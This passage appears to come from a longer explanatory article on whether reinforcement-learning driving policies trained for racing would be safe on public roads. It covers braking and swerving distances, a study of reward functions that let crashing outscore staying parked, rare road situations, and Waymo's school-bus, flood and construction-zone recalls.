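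A policy never drives drunk or falls asleep, but these advantages over human drivers don't depend on racing skill. A policy rewarded for lap time also learns to drive as fast as the tyres allow, which is dangerous on a public road.

Car control matters more in an emergency on a fast road. A car at speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*μg*) to stop, where *μ* and *g* are again the friction coefficient and gravity. Moving sideways a distance *y* at full grip takes √(2*y*/*μg*) seconds, so the distance needed to swerve grows only in proportion to speed. The table compares braking to a stop with moving two metres to the side, leaving out reaction time, the time the wheels take to turn and the space needed to straighten up.

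| Speed | Dry road (*μ* = 0.9): brake | Dry road: swerve | Wet road (*μ* = 0.5): brake | Wet road: swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 7 m | 7 m | 13 m | 10 m |
| 70 km/h | 21 m | 13 m | 39 m | 18 m |
| 100 km/h | 44 m | 19 m | 79 m | 25 m |

At 100 km/h on a wet road, a driver who can swerve at full grip needs less than a third of the distance to avoid an obstacle that they would need to brake to a stop. At city speeds on a dry road, braking works about as well as swerving and doesn't require an empty lane alongside. A car at 100 km/h travels 56 metres during a two-second glance at a phone, which is more than the difference between the swerving and braking distances, even in the wet.

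Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a slide, shows that control near the limit of tire grip saves lives. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimates that it roughly halves the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash. But American rules have required it on new cars since the 2012 model year, so these cars already correct many slides, and a policy with a racer's control would have less to add.

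### How much crashing a reward function permits

In a racing game, a driver who crashes loses a lap, so a reward for speed alone can be reasonable. On a road, the reward function must also set how much risk is worth taking to arrive sooner. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) tested this trade-off in published reward functions by comparing a trip that ends in a crash halfway with one where the car stays parked.

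Knox and colleagues closely studied ten reward functions. Nine of them allowed a comparison between driving until a crash and staying parked, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher. In the reward published with the CARLA simulator, for example, each metre of progress earns 1 point, while collision damage has a weight of 0.00002. Driving 500 metres and crashing scores about 501, and staying parked scores 0. One of the seven came from a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by road standards.

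They tested the other two by asking how often a policy could crash before staying parked scored better. One of these rewards trained a car to cross junctions. It gives 1 point for reaching the far side, takes away 10 for a collision and takes away 0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues assume a 20-metre crossing that takes four seconds and a limit of 20 seconds per attempt, which gives these totals:

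- Successful crossing: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
- Staying parked until time runs out: −1
- Crash halfway: −10 − 0.1 = −10.1

If *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, driving and staying parked score the same when:

−1 = 0.8*p* − 10.1(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.835

This is about five successful crossings for each crash, or 0.11 km per collision (five crossings of 20 metres, plus the 10 metres before the crash). A policy that crashed slightly less often would score better than a car that never moved.

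The strictest of the nine rewards broke even at 1.02 km per collision. Knox and colleagues calculate that this allows about 2,000 times as many crashes as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 would have, which implies that the teenager would drive roughly 2,000 km per collision. The junction reward would break even at that rate only if its collision penalty rose from 10 points to about 180,000.

Newer rewards do no better on this test. The 2026 policy that learned from half an hour of human driving earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 1 for a collision. Under that reward, a car that crashed on 49% of its trips would outscore a parked one. But the trained policy caused collisions in only 0.7% of scenes with replayed traffic, because training optimizes the score and a trip always scores higher without a crash. The break-even rate is the crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying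 parked, and it does not predict how often the trained policy will crash.

The reward's weights matter when the safer choice is slower. With the junction reward, each extra second of waiting loses 0.05 points, and colliding instead of crossing successfully loses about 11. A policy that maximized this reward would therefore accept an added collision risk of up to one in 220 to save a second, which a careful driver would find absurd.

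With a much larger penalty for crashing, a policy that crashes often early in training may learn that it is safest not to move. GT Sophy's cars did something similar when they pulled over to let the others pass. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the policy improves, until the penalty matches the risk people would accept on a real road.

They also found that in 13 of the 19 papers they surveyed, the designers rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, instead of good outcomes. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. All eight teams that described how they designed their rewards adjusted them by trial and error until the driving looked right, so the rewards may suit only the situations the designers watched.

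### Why rare situations dominate the risk

A car on a race track takes the same bends on every lap. On public roads, common hazards such as a car braking ahead come up so often that engineers can find and fix most of the driving policy's mistakes in handling them. The remaining danger comes increasingly from the many different situations that are each rare.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of dangerous situation, and a car meets each kind about once in 10 million miles, so it meets one of them about every 10,000 miles. In a million miles of testing, a company's cars will meet about 100 of these situations, nearly all of different kinds. If its engineers fix all of the roughly 95 kinds they see, more than 90% of the danger will remain. If only ten kinds of situation caused the same total danger, each would come up about ten times in the same million miles, and the engineers could probably fix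 them all.

A simulator contains only what its makers put in, and a reward function scores only what its designers thought to include. The Tartu policies drove past stop signs partly because they got no reward for stopping. Recordings of real traffic also become less useful once a policy leaves the recorded path. In *DriveZero*, cars that appear partway through a recording join the simulation only if the policy's car is within five metres of its recorded position and the new cars wouldn't hit anything on arrival. This avoids unrealistic collisions, but a policy that strays from the recorded path meets fewer new cars.

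Even a system with far more road experience than any of these policies can mishandle a rare condition such as a flood. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its software because, on faster roads, a car might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*). According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy, which kept cars away from floods while it developed a permanent fix.

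The arithmetic above is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts every kind of situation as a separate problem. A policy that brakes for a sofa on the road will probably also brake for a fridge, so one fix can cover many kinds of situation. Designers can also add disturbances without predicting specific events, as Gigaflow's designers did by making some simulated drivers blind to other vehicles. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes already reflects whatever rare situations its cars have met. The cars probably handle many of these by slowing down, stopping or asking for help, which usually prevents a crash but can cause other problems.

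### Failures that crash counts miss

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and directed its cars to pull over.

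A car waiting at a junction adds no crashes or miles to Waymo's safety figures, so the delays during the power cut barely affected them. Human drivers also block junctions during power cuts, but they don't all wait for an answer from the same remote team. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could block roads in an earthquake, flood or fire. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they hesitate less.

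The school bus failures had a different cause. Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the red lights were still flashing. Police issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to this fault. Separately, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the regulator to Waymo, mentions 19 illegal passes that the Austin school district had documented.

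Most of the reported incidents came after Waymo's November 2025 fix, and NHTSA is still investigating why. One incident, on 12 January 2026, shows that the software was not the only source of error. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. The car sent remote staff a query about whether the bus had active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

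Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so the Waymo car did no worse than the traffic around it. But this is one incident, and no published count compares how often Waymo's cars and human drivers pass the stopped buses they encounter. Nobody crashed in Austin, and drivers who illegally pass a stopped bus usually don't hit anyone, but the law requires them to stop because a child may step out.

Waymo's cars also had trouble with freeway construction zones in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six that drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix in April. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The report attributes the Bay Area entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo stopped freeway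 driving, updated its software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Problems continued after the update. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said that three had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said that the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It then suspended freeway driving in all its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so its published reductions don't measure how safe its cars are there.

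In both the school bus and the construction zone recalls, the software sometimes gave one sensible aim too much weight relative to another. Knox and colleagues look for this kind of mistake in reward functions, although Waymo doesn't say in its filings whether its engineers wrote the faulty priorities or the software learned them. Both versions of the software could have passed a test that checked each aim separately.

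A company can correct a mistake in every driverless car at once, whereas each human driver has to learn separately. But how well a fleet-wide update works depends on how well the engineers understand the fault. Waymo updated its whole fleet within weeks in both cases, and the incidents continued.

### What does carry over

Training methods seem more likely to carry over from racing to the road than the skills that racing policies learn. The Gran Turismo camera agent and Xiaomi's camera planner both trained with exact data that they did not have when driving. GT Sophy and Xiaomi's DriveRL both practised among a mixture of other drivers and in rare situations that engineers staged.

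In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Alex Kendall and colleagues at the British company Wayve used RL to train a policy in a full-size car on a short private road. The reward was the distance the car covered before the safety driver took over, and the car learned to follow the lane within a handful of attempts. Because a person judges what is dangerous, this reward avoids many of the problems that Knox and colleagues found, but it requires a safety driver who is ready to intervene. The car also only had to follow an empty lane, which is much simpler than driving in city traffic.

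In July 2024, Toyota Research Institute and Stanford University made two driverless sports cars drift around a track close together, controlling them beyond normal grip. Toyota presented the work as a step towards helping drivers keep control on wet or icy roads. The cars combined a neural network model of the tyres with an optimiser that planned the manoeuvre, so the demonstration is better evidence for learned models of grip than for policies trained by RL. This kind of control is still the clearest route from racing to road safety, because a similar system could take over for the second or two of a skid and leave the rest of the driving to a person.

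The most direct evidence for RL in traffic is Xiaomi's small fleet. *DriveZero* reports that the version for real roads trains partly by self-play, because replayed and rule-based cars don't respond as real drivers do. Self-play could make the policy better at negotiating with other drivers, although it led the Tartu policies to rely too much on others to give way. On the road, the policy also steers towards points along its planned route instead of the recorded car's later positions.

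Xiaomi could fairly easily provide evidence about safety by publishing its mileage and injury crashes. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower than the human rate. Fifty cars driving 50 miles a day each would cover that in less than a year. The human rate in Chinese cities may differ, and if people in the cars took over whenever the policy was about to crash, the result would measure the policy and its supervisors together.
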